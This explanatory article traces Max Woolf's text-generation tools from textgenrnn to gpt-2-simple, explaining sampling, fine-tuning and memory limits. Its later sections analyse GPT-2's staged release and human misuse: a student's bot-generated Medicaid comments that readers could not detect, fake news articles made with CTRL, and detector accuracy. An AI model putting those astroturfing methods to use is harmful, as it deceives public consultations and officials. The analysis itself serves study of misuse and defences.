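# Max Woolf's text generation tools: textgenrnn, gpt-2-simple and aitextgen

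## textgenrnn and character-level text generation, 2018

Max Woolf is a data scientist at the media company BuzzFeed who also writes free software and a technical blog. His Python packages textgenrnn, gpt-2-simple and aitextgen let people with little technical background train a text generator on writing samples they choose.

Each package runs a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A token can be a character, a word or a fragment of a word. The oldest package, textgenrnn, normally uses single characters. To generate text, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. It does not plan sentences in advance, so the coherence of the output depends on how good the probabilities are.

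### Where the probabilities come from

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explains training with a vocabulary of four letters (h, e, l, o) and a single training word, "hello". Given "h", his example network starts out with a score of 1.0 for "h", 2.2 for "e", −3.0 for "l" and 4.1 for "o". The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all four exponentials. This gives "o" about 84% and "e", the correct letter, only 12.5%. Training then shifts each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by a tiny amount, in whichever direction raises the score of "e" and lowers the others. One step might lift "e" from 2.2 to 2.3. After very many steps, the predictions match the training text.

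Even in a word as short as "hello", a network needs some information about earlier letters to predict the next one. The first "l" is followed by another "l" and the second by "o", so the current letter alone is not enough.

Training reduces the loss, L = −(1/N) Σ log P(cₜ | c₁ … cₜ₋₁), which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next character in a text of N characters. The university course page *Character-Level Language Modeling* notes that OpenAI's later GPT-3 and GPT-4 use the same loss, with some 50,000 tokens in place of about 65 characters.

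The user of a trained model still has to decide how strongly the random draw should favor likely tokens. The temperature, T, controls this. The model divides every score by T before the softmax, so that pᵢ ∝ exp(zᵢ/T), where zᵢ is the score of token i and ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1. Stewart (2016) explains in *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs* that setting T to 0.5 amounts to squaring the probabilities and rescaling them. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2 the probabilities are more even than at T = 1, at about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

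A low temperature favors the most common single answer, which doesn't always make the output more accurate. Stewart imagines a person who, when asked what day it is, answers "I don't know" 30% of the time and names each of the seven days 10% of the time. A model with exactly these frequencies would, at T = 0.5, answer "I don't know" 56% of the time, because squaring the probabilities favors that answer even though the person names a day 70% of the time. At temperatures close to zero, the text tends to repeat itself. Karpathy's model trained on the investor Paul Graham's essays got stuck on "they were all the same thing that was a startup". High temperatures produce more variety and more spelling mistakes.

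### From char-RNN to textgenrnn

Karpathy released the code behind his post as char-rnn, and "char-RNN" became the general name for a recurrent neural network that generates text one character at a time. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the text, a list of numbers h, and updates it with each new character: hₜ = tanh(A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ). Here xₜ is the current character in numerical form, A and B are grids of parameters, and tanh maps every result into the range from −1 to 1. A third grid converts h into scores for the next character. In practice Karpathy used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a variant with a more elaborate update that makes it easier to retain information over many steps.

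Karpathy's experiments suggest what such a network learns first. Trained on *War and Peace*, it produced jumbled letters with spaces after 100 training steps. It spelled short words like "we" and "his" after 500, and by about 2,000 it was producing quotation marks and the names of the novel's characters. Structure over longer distances was harder. A model trained on a mathematics textbook opened a proof and closed it as a lemma, which Karpathy thought was probably because the opening was by then too far back.

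Woolf (2017) ran into the same limit when he generated cards for the game Magic: The Gathering for a blog post. He adapted an example program from Keras, a library for building neural networks from ready-made layers. The program took in 40 characters and predicted the 41st. Woolf chose the cards because they have a strict format, so anyone can check whether the output follows it. With the example's original training text, Nietzsche, he had found bad imitations hard to tell from the real thing. The generated cards mostly followed the format, except for the numbers at the end that give a creature's strength. A card is much longer than 40 characters, and Woolf suspected that the network could not learn those numbers because the relevant part of the card was no longer in its input. The final loss was about 0.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of 74% on the right character, so the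 network could predict most characters correctly and still get a creature's strength wrong.

The textgenrnn repository dates from August 2017, according to ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Its default network follows the design of an earlier model called DeepMoji, and Woolf gives the network's dimensions in the project's README, *textgenrnn*. The input is a window of up to 40 characters. An embedding layer replaces each character with a list of 100 numbers, which training adjusts so that characters with similar uses get similar lists. Those lists go into an LSTM layer with 128 cells, whose outputs go into a second LSTM layer of the same size.

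A plain char-RNN predicts from its top layer alone. textgenrnn adds skip connections, which carry the embeddings and the first LSTM's outputs straight to the next stage alongside the second LSTM's outputs. Each position in the window is then represented by 100 + 128 + 128 = 356 numbers. The skip connections help mostly during training, when corrections to the parameters travel backward through the network and tend to fade on the way. The shortcuts give these corrections a more direct route to the lower layers.

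Next, an attention layer computes one score for each position in the window, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the 40 lists into one. Positions that matter more for the next character count for more in the average. A last layer converts the average into probabilities for up to 394 characters, including capitals, punctuation and emoji. These dimensions imply roughly 430,000 parameters, which is consistent with the file's 2 MB size. Karpathy's Paul Graham model had about 3.5 million.

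That file is important for beginners because it holds a network that Woolf had already trained on hundreds of thousands of Reddit posts from many subreddits (the site's topic forums). Users can fine-tune this network, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of texts. Fine-tuning changes all the layers, but the network has already learned spelling, punctuation and internet idiom. Woolf also trained the bundled network with a context label for each text, so that the recurrent layers would learn general language and less of any one source's habits. He recommended at least 2,000 to 5,000 documents for fine-tuning, and longer training for smaller collections. He admitted that there was no good rule for telling when a model was "good".

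KDnuggets' *Generating Text with RNNs in 4 Lines of Code* describes an outside trial from June 2018, in which the bundled network was fine-tuned on about 12,000 of Donald Trump's tweets, with ten passes in about half an hour. At a temperature of 0.5, the output included "The world will be interviewed on @foxandfriends at 7:30pm. Enjoy!", which is a plausible tweet except that the world can't be interviewed. At 0.9, the output became incoherent, as in "It is absolutely dumbers for well tonight." At 0.1, the longer tweets kept repeating "great people", while the short ones were simple thank-you messages, perhaps close copies of real ones.

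### The May 2018 tutorial

In May 2018 Woolf published a tutorial that removed most of the remaining obstacles to using textgenrnn. It came with a Colaboratory notebook, a web page of code that runs on Google's servers, with free use of a graphics processor (GPU). Woolf put the normal price of such a GPU machine at $0.57 an hour. Users uploaded a text file, clicked through the cells of code and downloaded the trained network, which could then generate text on an ordinary computer. His Magic experiment a year earlier had cost only $3.26 for four hours and 20 minutes of GPU time, but he'd had to rent and set up the machine first.

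The tutorial's first run trained a new network from scratch on 1.1 MB of Shakespeare's plays. One full pass through the text, or epoch, took 5 to 6 minutes on the free GPU and 84 minutes on a modern CPU. Woolf printed a sample generated at a temperature of 0.5 after 50 minutes of training, or about nine passes. It is correctly laid out as a play, with speeches in lines of verse under the names of real Shakespearean characters, Lucentio and Gloucester, in capitals and followed by a colon. The meter is looser than Woolf's description, "close to iambic pentameter", suggests. "And let the place and then receives" alternates weak and strong beats but has four strong beats instead of five, and another line has sixteen syllables. Most of the words are English, with an occasional "brieved" or "smaster", but the text makes little sense. Lucentio's speech opens with "And then shall good grave to my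 wife thee", and the rest is no clearer.

More training would have improved the spelling, but it also risks overfitting, in which the network learns the training texts so closely that its output repeats them. Karpathy had seen something similar when his model of the Linux source code reproduced the standard GNU license text at the top of a made-up file. Woolf's notebook let users withhold a share of the character sequences from training, which made verbatim copying harder, and then test the network on them. If predictions get worse on the withheld sequences while they improve on the training sequences, the network is overfitting. The test is rough because the withheld sequences overlap with their neighbors in the same file. In the README, Woolf praised textgenrnn for learning "so well" that users must raise the temperature significantly to get creative output from heavily trained models,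 but an overfitted model would behave in much the same way.

Woolf also advised people who wanted a bigger network to add layers before making them wider. He wrote that four LSTM layers of 128 cells would do better than one layer of 512, unless the training text was larger than 10 MB. His reason was the attention layer, which takes in the output of every layer below it, so each extra layer gives the final prediction another processed version of the text to use. The deep version is also smaller, with about 510,000 LSTM parameters against 1.26 million for the wide one, and a smaller network has less room to memorize a short file. That may be why he made an exception for large files. Woolf gave no measurements for the comparison, so it is best read as a rule of thumb.

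For the second run he switched from characters to words. A word-level model can't misspell anything, because it only picks whole words from a list. It also needs a shorter window, 8 words instead of 40 characters, which speeds up training considerably. But textgenrnn's word mode converted everything to lowercase and treated each punctuation mark as a separate token, so the output needed editing by hand before use. The model file was also larger, because the network must store an embedding for each word. The default limit was 10,000 words, while a character-level model has a vocabulary of 200 to 300 characters. At 100 numbers per word, the embeddings alone come to a million parameters, more than twice as many as the entire bundled network has.

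The training text this time was 3.3 MB of Reddit titles, the top 20,000 posts of 2017 from each of r/politics and r/technology. Woolf set the number of passes to 50 and sampled at a temperature of 1.0. One result was "equifax breach fallout : your salary is dead". Another, "sanders uses texas shooter ' s iphone sales", mixes the two subreddits in one headline. Company names and politicians appear where a headline would have them, and the clipped grammar is right, but the events are nonsense. Woolf considered this model much better trained than the Shakespeare one, which seems fair, but the two runs differed in the amount of text, the number of passes and the type of token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching to words. Headlines are also easier to imitate convincingly, because a reader who doesn't know the story will fill in a good deal.

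Selecting the best output makes such samples look even better. Woolf warned in the README that even a heavily trained network would not produce good text every time, and that the people behind viral posts usually generated a lot of text, then picked and edited the best. People used textgenrnn in the same way. The press coverage and projects that Woolf lists in a later version of the README include Halloween costumes in the *New York Times* and pizza recipes that somebody cooked.

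Woolf used the notebook to train many models for r/SubredditNN, a subreddit where the only posters were neural-network bots, each trained on other subreddits. An older forum of bots, r/SubredditSimulator, had relied mainly on Markov chains, according to ecosyste.ms' *SubredditSimulator*. A Markov chain is a simpler model that counts which token follows each short sequence in the source text, then draws from those counts. According to the teaching notebook *textgenrnn*, the two differ in memory, since a chain uses a fixed window, whereas a recurrent network can in theory use everything that came before. By default, however, textgenrnn used only the previous 40 characters.

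textgenrnn could keep track of enough text to write a funny title, but in anything longer it would have lost the start of most sentences before reaching the end. Woolf wrote in the tutorial that text-generating networks "aren't at the point where they can write entire articles by themselves", but that there were plenty of ways to use them for fun. OpenAI announced GPT-2 nine months after the tutorial.

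## gpt-2-simple and the 2019 tutorial on custom GPT-2 text

The AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. It had trained the model in four sizes but published only the smallest. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was worried that people would use large models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples included fake news articles, impersonation and spam. It also withheld the training code and text. OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild the model anyway, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

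The larger models followed over nine months. OpenAI began calling this a staged release in May, when it published the second size. According to Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the intervals let OpenAI study how people used one size before deciding on the next. By November other groups had released larger language models, but OpenAI still completed the sequence to give other developers a full staged release to learn from. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) confirms the date of the final release.

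| Released | Parameters | Name on early pages | Size on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million (124M) | 117M | 500 MB |
| May 2019 | 355 million (355M) | 345M | 1.5 GB |
| August 2019 | 774 million (774M) | 762M | 3 GB |
| November 5, 2019 | 1,558 million (1.5B) | 1.5B | about 6 GB, at 4 bytes per parameter |

OpenAI miscounted the parameters when it first named the models, so "117M" and "124M" are the same model, as are "345M" and "355M".

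### Pretraining and byte pair encoding

A char-RNN trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so it has to learn from the user's file alone that letters form words and that sentences end with a period. OpenAI had already trained GPT-2 on 40 GB of text from 8 million web pages, about 36,000 times as much as the Shakespeare file in Woolf's 2018 tutorial. OpenAI chose pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3, to get text of reasonable quality. It trained the model on the usual task of predicting the next token.

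Fine-tuning therefore starts from parameters that already give sensible probabilities for most English text, and training on the user's file only has to shift them toward a particular subject and format. Woolf notes in the package's README, *gpt-2-simple*, that the output can include idioms that are not in that file. textgenrnn's bundled network had a little of this advantage because Woolf had trained it on Reddit posts, but the smallest GPT-2 has nearly 300 times as many parameters.

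GPT-2 also uses much more context. It is a transformer, a type of network in which each layer compares every token with all the earlier tokens in the window, rather than updating a running summary. The layer then takes a weighted average of the information in those tokens, much as textgenrnn's single attention layer does. The window is 1,024 tokens long, or three to four paragraphs by Woolf's estimate, compared with textgenrnn's default of 40 characters, so a name from the first sentence is still available at the end of a short story.

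The tokens are fragments of text that OpenAI selected by byte pair encoding. The method starts with single bytes, which for plain English are single characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in a large sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats. In the sample "low low lower", the first merge could join "l" and "o", and the next would join "lo" and "w". "Low" is then a single token and "lower" is three: "low", "e" and "r". After about 50,000 merges, common words are single tokens and rare words are split into several.

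Woolf described byte pair encoding as a compromise between character tokens and word tokens, the two modes of textgenrnn. It keeps the capitals, which textgenrnn's word mode lost, and still shortens the sequence. It can also represent any word, because it can fall back on single bytes. However, users have to set the output length in tokens, so the number of words varies. The encoding also works poorly for languages such as Russian, Chinese and Japanese, because OpenAI derived the merges from mostly English text. A Cyrillic letter takes up two bytes, and few merges join those bytes, so a Russian sentence fills the context window much sooner than an English one.

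### From OpenAI's code to a Python package

OpenAI's February release included code for generating text with the small model. Fine-tuning also requires code that draws samples from the user's file, computes the loss and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The programmer Neil Shepperd added this in a fork, a separately developed copy of OpenAI's repository.

The job was manageable because OpenAI had published the small model's parameters and the code for its layers. TensorFlow, the Google library the code uses, calculates the parameter changes automatically once a programmer defines the loss. So withholding the training code did little to stop people from fine-tuning the small model. It was a bigger obstacle to anyone who wanted to train a GPT-2 from scratch, who also lacked the 40 GB of text and would need far more computing power.

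Shepperd's program ran from the command line. Somebody soon made a Colaboratory notebook that copied the fork onto one of Google's free GPU machines, but users still had to work with the raw scripts. Woolf recalled waiting months for someone to turn this into a simple tool, then writing gpt-2-simple himself when nobody did. The package was already public when OpenAI released the 355M model in early May, less than three months after announcing GPT-2.

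The early versions handled only the small model. Woolf was working on support for the 355M model within days of its release and added it soon after. The release notes, which the software security company Safety CLI reproduces, credit Shepperd with the memory-saving technique that made this support possible.

gpt-2-simple contains little new machine learning, and Woolf was open about that. The README says it combines OpenAI's code for managing the model files, Shepperd's code for fine-tuning, and the output functions from textgenrnn. Woolf's contribution was an interface of a few commands. A complete program downloads the model, opens a TensorFlow session, fine-tunes on a named text file and generates a sample, with one line for each step.

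### The tutorial of September 2019

Woolf published a tutorial for the package on September 4, 2019, with his own Colaboratory notebook. The first cells install gpt-2-simple and download the 124M model, which Woolf recommended as the best balance of speed, size and creativity. He thought the 355M model might do better for people with more than 10 MB of text. The user then drags a text file into the browser window, types its name into a cell and starts fine-tuning. The default is 1,000 steps, which took about 45 minutes on the free GPU. Google could end a session after about four hours, so the notebook also has cells that copy the finished model to the user's Google Drive.

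During training, the notebook prints the current loss and a running average. Woolf told readers to ignore the absolute value, since text quality is subjective, and to watch whether the average was still falling. If it had stopped, more training might not help.

One example is a log that a user saved in November 2022 from a run of Woolf's notebook on the small model. The training file was short, at 100,058 tokens, and appears to be an English translation of an old Dutch diary. The last column gives the typical probability that the model assigned to the correct next token, calculated from the current loss.

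| Step | Minutes | Current loss | Running average | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3% |
| 200 | 7.5 | 1.31 | 2.41 | 27% |
| 400 | 15 | 0.15 | 1.36 | 86% |
| 600 | 23 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 92% |
| 800 | 31 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 95% |

By step 800 the model had overfit and largely memorized the diary, since nobody can guess 95% of the next words in a diary they haven't read. Each step processes at least one full window of text, so the run had gone through the file eight times or more. Woolf's rule of thumb would not have caught this. The current loss was nearly flat from about step 500, but the average was still dropping at step 800 because it includes the high values from the start of the run. A user who waited for the average to level off would have trained for far too long. The level of the loss itself would have been a better warning here.

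As a precaution for files under 1 MB, Woolf suggests in the notebook cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, to a tenth of its default. This user left it at the default. Shepperd's fork could also measure the loss on a separate file, a more direct test for overfitting, but Woolf doesn't mention this option in the notebook's instructions.

Even so, the samples in the log do not simply repeat the diary. At step 200 the diarist mentions "the death of Macaulay Culkin", and at step 600 she reads "OBAMA!" in a newspaper. Neither name can have come from the diary, so both must come from the 8 million web pages. The loss measures predictions that follow the diary's real text, but when the model generates, it continues its own text, and one odd word can lead it away from anything it has memorized.

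The last step in the tutorial is generating text. The user can supply an opening phrase and ask for up to 20 texts at once. Woolf found that GPT-2 worked best at temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0, while other generators did better at 0.2 to 0.5. The package also offers nucleus sampling, which Woolf adapted from Shepperd's fork. This method draws only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 0.9 and three tokens at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it drops the third and rescales the others to about 0.67 and 0.33. This prevents most bizarre choices without making the most likely token as dominant as a low temperature would.

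None of these settings guarantees a good result. Woolf repeated the warning he had given about textgenrnn and noted that one of OpenAI's demonstrations had taken 25 tries.

### Short texts and their markers

GPT-2 generates text until it reaches the length the user has set, which suits stories better than headlines or jokes. Fine-tuning on a plain file of headlines doesn't solve this problem, because the model processes the file as one long text with no reliable sign of where each headline begins or ends.

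Woolf's solution was to put a fixed marker before each item and another after it. During fine-tuning, the model learns that an item follows the start marker and that the end marker follows the item. To generate a headline, the user prompts the model with the start marker. The package then cuts the output at the first end marker and removes the start marker. This version of GPT-2 can't stop early, so the package makes the cut only after generation has finished. Woolf therefore advised users to set a shorter length to save time. If the input is a spreadsheet file with a single column, the package adds the markers itself.

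The tutorial's example used the 16,000 highest-scoring titles posted between January and March 2019 to r/AskReddit, a forum where people ask each other questions. The file was only 1.3 MB. The fine-tuned model wrote convincing questions, but Woolf saw that some were "very close to existing /r/AskReddit titles". He recommended less training or more data, and told readers to check that their output was unique.

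The near-copies aren't surprising, because the small model has almost 100 parameters for every character in that file and can easily memorize a whole title of about 80 characters. AskReddit questions also tend to follow a few patterns, so a model could produce something close to an existing title without having memorized it. A reader can't tell whether the joke in a generated question came from the model or from a Reddit user, and the package has no function for checking.

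### The memory limit

By the time of the tutorial, OpenAI had released three sizes of GPT-2, but users could fine-tune only two of them on the free machines. Woolf reported that the 124M model already reached the memory limits of consumer graphics cards. The 355M model needed special techniques to fit on a server GPU. The 774M model ran out of memory even with those techniques, although users could still generate text from it without fine-tuning.

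Fine-tuning needs much more memory than generation because it stores more than the model's parameters, or weights, which take up 4 bytes each. Training also needs a gradient for each parameter, which gives the direction and size of its correction. Adam, the usual method for applying corrections, keeps two running averages per parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. At 4 bytes for each of these four numbers, the total is roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or about 2 GB for the 124M model, 5.7 GB for 355M, 12.4 GB for 774M and 25 GB for 1.5B.

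Training the 774M model also has to store activations, the intermediate results from every layer, because it uses them again when it works backward through the network to find the gradients. The attention calculations take the most memory. Each one compares every token in the window with every other and fills a table of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, or about 4 MB. The model has 36 layers with 20 such tables each, so a single copy of them all takes up another 3 GB. That brings the total to more than 15 GB before any other activations. The GPU in the diary run had just under 16 GB, which fits with Woolf's report that the model would not train.

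The special technique for the 355M model was gradient checkpointing. The program stores the activations of only a few layers and recalculates the others when it needs them, so training takes longer but uses less memory. Shepperd built it into his fork with code that OpenAI had published separately, and admitted that he had chosen the stored layers by hand and "poorly". It still saved enough memory to train the 355M model. But checkpointing can't reduce the 16 bytes per parameter, which alone filled most of the GPU's memory for the 774M model.

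Shepperd later wrote a program that examines the whole calculation, chooses which results to keep and which to recompute, and stays within a memory limit that the user sets. With it he fine-tuned the 1.5B model on a single graphics card in slightly less than 12 GB, with very little slowdown. He also recommended replacing Adam with plain gradient descent, which needs no running averages and so halves the illustrative figure to 8 bytes per parameter, or about 12.5 GB. That is still more than 12 GB even before counting activations, so the program presumably applied some gradients and discarded them before computing the rest.

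The method was not for beginners, because users first had to build a separate program written in Haskell. In the October 2021 version of his notebook, Woolf still told users that they could not fine-tune the two largest models.

### gpt-2-cloud-run

Some users wanted to put their fine-tuned model on a website for others to try. Most AI tutorials of the time explained how to do this with a small model on an ordinary web server. GPT-2 was too large to run well this way, and a server with a GPU costs the same whether or not anyone visits. Running one for a month would cost about $410 at the $0.57 an hour that Woolf had quoted for a GPU machine in 2018. A single server could also fail if the page suddenly became popular.

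Woolf's solution was gpt-2-cloud-run, a small web app that he started on May 4, 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms' *gpt-2-cloud-run*. It runs on Cloud Run, a Google service that starts a copy of a program when a request arrives, adds copies when traffic is heavy, and charges only for the time spent handling requests. An app that was busy less than 7% of the month cost nothing, and beyond that the price was $0.10 an hour.

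Seven percent of a month is about 50 hours. Cloud Run had no GPUs at the time, so generation was slow, taking 10 seconds per 100 tokens and about two minutes for a text of the maximum length. The free allowance therefore covered about 1,500 full-length texts a month, or 18,000 texts of 100 tokens. After that, each full-length text cost about a third of a cent.

Cloud Run also limited each copy to 2 GB of memory, which ruled out every model except the smallest. According to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, gpt-2-simple had to be changed to keep even that model under 2 GB when it loaded, which Woolf called the "critical point for cloud services". Memory leaks could still push a copy over the limit after enough requests. It would then crash and lose the text in progress, but Cloud Run soon started another.

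Woolf used the app for his generators of Reddit titles and Magic: The Gathering cards, the latter being the subject of his 2017 experiment. Cloud Run has since become less restrictive. Google's *How to Run Transformers.js on Cloud Run GPUs* describes GPUs with 24 GB of memory, in a service that still shuts down completely when there are no requests.

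## What the public models could do while larger ones were withheld

In October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the 1.5B model, Harvard undergraduate Max Weiss used the smallest GPT-2 and Woolf's notebook to write more than half of the comments in a US government consultation. Weiss studied government, and in Harvard's *How I hacked the government (it was easier than you may think)* he calls himself "a very novice coder". He had spent the summer campaigning for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. He saw how much work went into collecting good comments from the public and realized that a program could produce them in bulk.

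### The Idaho comments

Idaho had asked for federal permission to add work requirements to its Medicaid program, and the agency in charge was collecting public comments on the request. Such comments carry some legal weight. Courts had already blocked similar programs in three states, partly because officials had ignored public objections.

In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss describes fine-tuning the model on comments from 21 earlier consultations in 17 states, all about similar proposals. He downloaded 18,896 comments, many of them based on campaign templates. To avoid overfitting, he deleted duplicates and moved recurring sentences from the longer comments into separate items, which raised the total to 23,472. He also replaced the names of other states with "Idaho", their major cities with "Boise" and their governors with "Little", after Governor Brad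 Little.

The fine-tuned model generated 179,034 comments at a temperature of 0.7. Weiss limited them to about 100 words each because longer texts leave more room for repetition and nonsense. He read 2,082 and selected 1,001 (48%) that he found coherent and relevant. He cut any unfinished sentence from the end of each and added a short tag so that the agency could find it later.

Weiss submitted his comments between October 26 and 30. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments the agency received. On November 4, the first working day after the consultation closed, he told the agency which ones were his and withdrew them.

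The largest group of generated comments opposed the work requirements, as the training comments had. They mentioned lost coverage, paperwork and costs to the state, and included invented personal experience, such as 35 years as a social worker. Weiss didn't catch every error when reading the comments. One says, "My daughter was laid off from her job one week after her termination."

Weiss tested whether people could recognize the generated comments by recruiting respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. They first sorted six comments as generated or genuine, including three he had chosen because they were obviously machine-written. The 108 respondents, out of 198, who got at least five right then each judged 20 comments from a pool of 50 generated and 50 genuine ones, and could double a $1 fee by scoring well. They were right 49.63% of the time.

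Even the differences between respondents look like chance. If all 108 had flipped coins, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 11 percentage points, and it was actually 10.4. Nobody got more than 15 out of 20, about what the luckiest of 108 coin-flippers would get.

Respondents mostly assumed that a person had written the comments, answering "human" for 69% of the generated ones and 67% of the genuine ones. A few of the genuine ones still contained "[Insert Comment Here]", probably from a campaign form, and more than half of the people who saw the genuine comment "WORK REQUIREMENTS ARE ILLEGAL." thought a bot had written it.

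### Why the task suited a small model

Respondents saw only comments that Weiss had approved, and he had rejected more than half of the 2,082 he read. At the respondents' pace of 13.5 seconds per comment, that reading would have taken him about eight hours. Reading all 179,034 would take about 670 hours and, at the same acceptance rate, yield some 86,000 usable comments. Weiss thought software could do the filtering, but he didn't try it.

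The format also helped, because a public comment is a few sentences long and usually repeats one of a handful of arguments. The model didn't have to stay coherent over a long text. Some of its sentences may also have been copied from the training data. Two of the comments that Weiss prints open with the same 20 words, about a waiver that "has problems as it is currently written". The model had probably memorized this line from a campaign template. Weiss describes the comments as unique, but his methods don't include a comparison with the training file. If a comment consisted largely of copied sentences, respondents who took it for human writing were mostly right.

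The choice of respondents may also matter. Solaiman and colleagues cite a study by Daphne Ippolito and others in which Mechanical Turk workers also guessed at about chance, while university students who had first gone through examples as a group did much better. An agency official who reads such comments for a living might be more like the students.

Weiss didn't test a larger GPT-2, although Woolf's notebook also supported the 355M model. His survey could hardly have shown an improvement, because respondents were already guessing. A larger model might have given him fewer comments to discard, or longer coherent ones, but withholding the 1.5B model prevented very little for this task.

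People could also flood a public consultation without a language model. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all websites alike. According to Weiss, search-and-replace programs produced 96% of them. These programs fill slots in a template with interchangeable phrases, so a sentence with eight slots and three options for each has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible versions.

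Researchers uncovered the templates by analyzing the text after the consultation had closed. Weiss's main worry was that GPT-2 would make this impossible, because its comments don't share a template. That is plausible, but his survey tested only human readers, and software might have detected the repeated opening sentence. As a first remedy, he recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. They aren't foolproof, but they work the same way whether a comment comes from a template or a neural network.

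### Woolf's test of fake news

Woolf had published his own experiment with generated fake news a month earlier, on September 30, 2019. He used CTRL, a model that the software company Salesforce had released that month. CTRL had 1.6 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest GPT-2 then available and slightly more than the version OpenAI was withholding.

Users of CTRL start with a control code, a word that selects a type of text. One code lets them add a web address, and the model writes a matching page. A news address often contains the outlet's name, the date and a few words of the headline, which give the model a good deal of information about the article. Woolf invented addresses for articles that did not exist. The first was for a *Washington Post* story and included "trump-likes-fortnite", a reference to the video game Fortnite.

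Woolf set the temperature to 0, so the model always chose the most probable token. The same address therefore always produced the same article, and he could not keep generating until he got a lucky result, the way OpenAI had for the GPT-2 demonstration that took 25 tries. He edited the articles only by cutting them off at the end.

The Fortnite article reads like a routine political story, with quotations from Trump, a congressman and an unnamed official. When Woolf changed "likes" to "despises", he got a different article that he thought had adapted very well. But it opens by calling Fortnite the president's new favorite game, and only later says that he lost interest. An article about Apple's bankruptcy uses the right financial vocabulary but gets some facts wrong. In the weakest piece, the headline says MIT has solved P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science, but the text credits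 the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Another article says the television series *Firefly* will get a new season in 2018, although that year had already ended.

These five articles show that a public model could write passable fake news, but not how often it would do so or how many people would believe it. Woolf chose the subjects, and his readers knew from the start that the articles were fake. He expected some readers to find them unconvincing for that reason, and asked whether they would have noticed that an article was fake if a respected source had tweeted it. Answering that would have required a test with readers who didn't already know.

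Woolf defended the experiment by arguing that people recognize fake news more easily if they know what the tools can do. He thought the real problem was distribution, because social media platforms rewarded false stories and did too little about repeat offenders, whether a person or a machine had written the stories. The argument is strong for news, where a single handwritten lie can reach millions of people. It is weaker for public consultations, where comments count without being shared and the advantage of a text generator is that it can produce a thousand different ones.

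Earlier that September, Woolf had also predicted that people would use GPT-2 more for "mass-producing crazy erotica" than for fake news. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) doesn't compare the two uses, but it supports his point about distribution. In one batch of AI-written posts, some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none, probably because some of the posting accounts were more popular. In October 2026, however, OpenAI rated a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that these were the company's first high-impact cases.

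### OpenAI's evidence in 2019

Model size did affect longer texts, up to a point. For OpenAI, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain surveyed readers of news stories that GPT-2 had generated from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. Each respondent rated one story's believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers converted the sum of the three ratings to a credibility score from 1 to 10.

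The average score was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for 774M and 6.91 for 1.5B. With 200 respondents per model, only the increase from 355M to 774M was statistically significant. A score of 6.91 is equivalent to an average rating of nearly 3 out of 4. Software removed stray advertisements from the stories, but nobody selected the best ones, so the scores are a better guide to typical output than Woolf's articles or Weiss's comments. They don't cover the 124M model that Weiss used.

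OpenAI reported that in an earlier survey with hand-picked stories, 72% of one group found the generated articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. Solaiman and colleagues describe respondents who noticed inaccuracies but accepted the story because it seemed plausible. One reader of a story from the 355M model objected to its suggestion that the United States and North Korea had fought "2 long and bitter nuclear wars". In the later survey, nobody wrote that they suspected a machine.

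OpenAI also built a detector that recognized text from the 1.5B model with about 95% accuracy, and warned that this was too low to rely on by itself. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a consultation receives 10,000 comments, 100 of them generated, and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 95 generated comments and 495 genuine ones, so about five out of six flagged comments come from real people. OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 99.9%, the detector in this example would flag only about 10 genuine comments.

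Weiss's comments might have been harder to detect than OpenAI's test samples. They were short, and the detector's accuracy passed 90% only at around 70 words. They also came from a fine-tuned model. Solaiman and colleagues report that accuracy dropped to 76% when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews but kept a detector built for the original model. But the smallest GPT-2 was the easiest to detect. A simple detector identified its output with 88% accuracy at a temperature of 1, against 74% for the 1.5B model. Nobody seems to have tried a detector on the Idaho comments, so it is hard to say whether they would have been harder to detect overall.

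By November 2019 OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Its staff had been monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by mid-May, but no sign that the people involved had the skills to do anything serious. OpenAI acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would be harder to observe. Weiss, a student working alone, would also have escaped this kind of monitoring because he had no reason to discuss his plan on such a forum.

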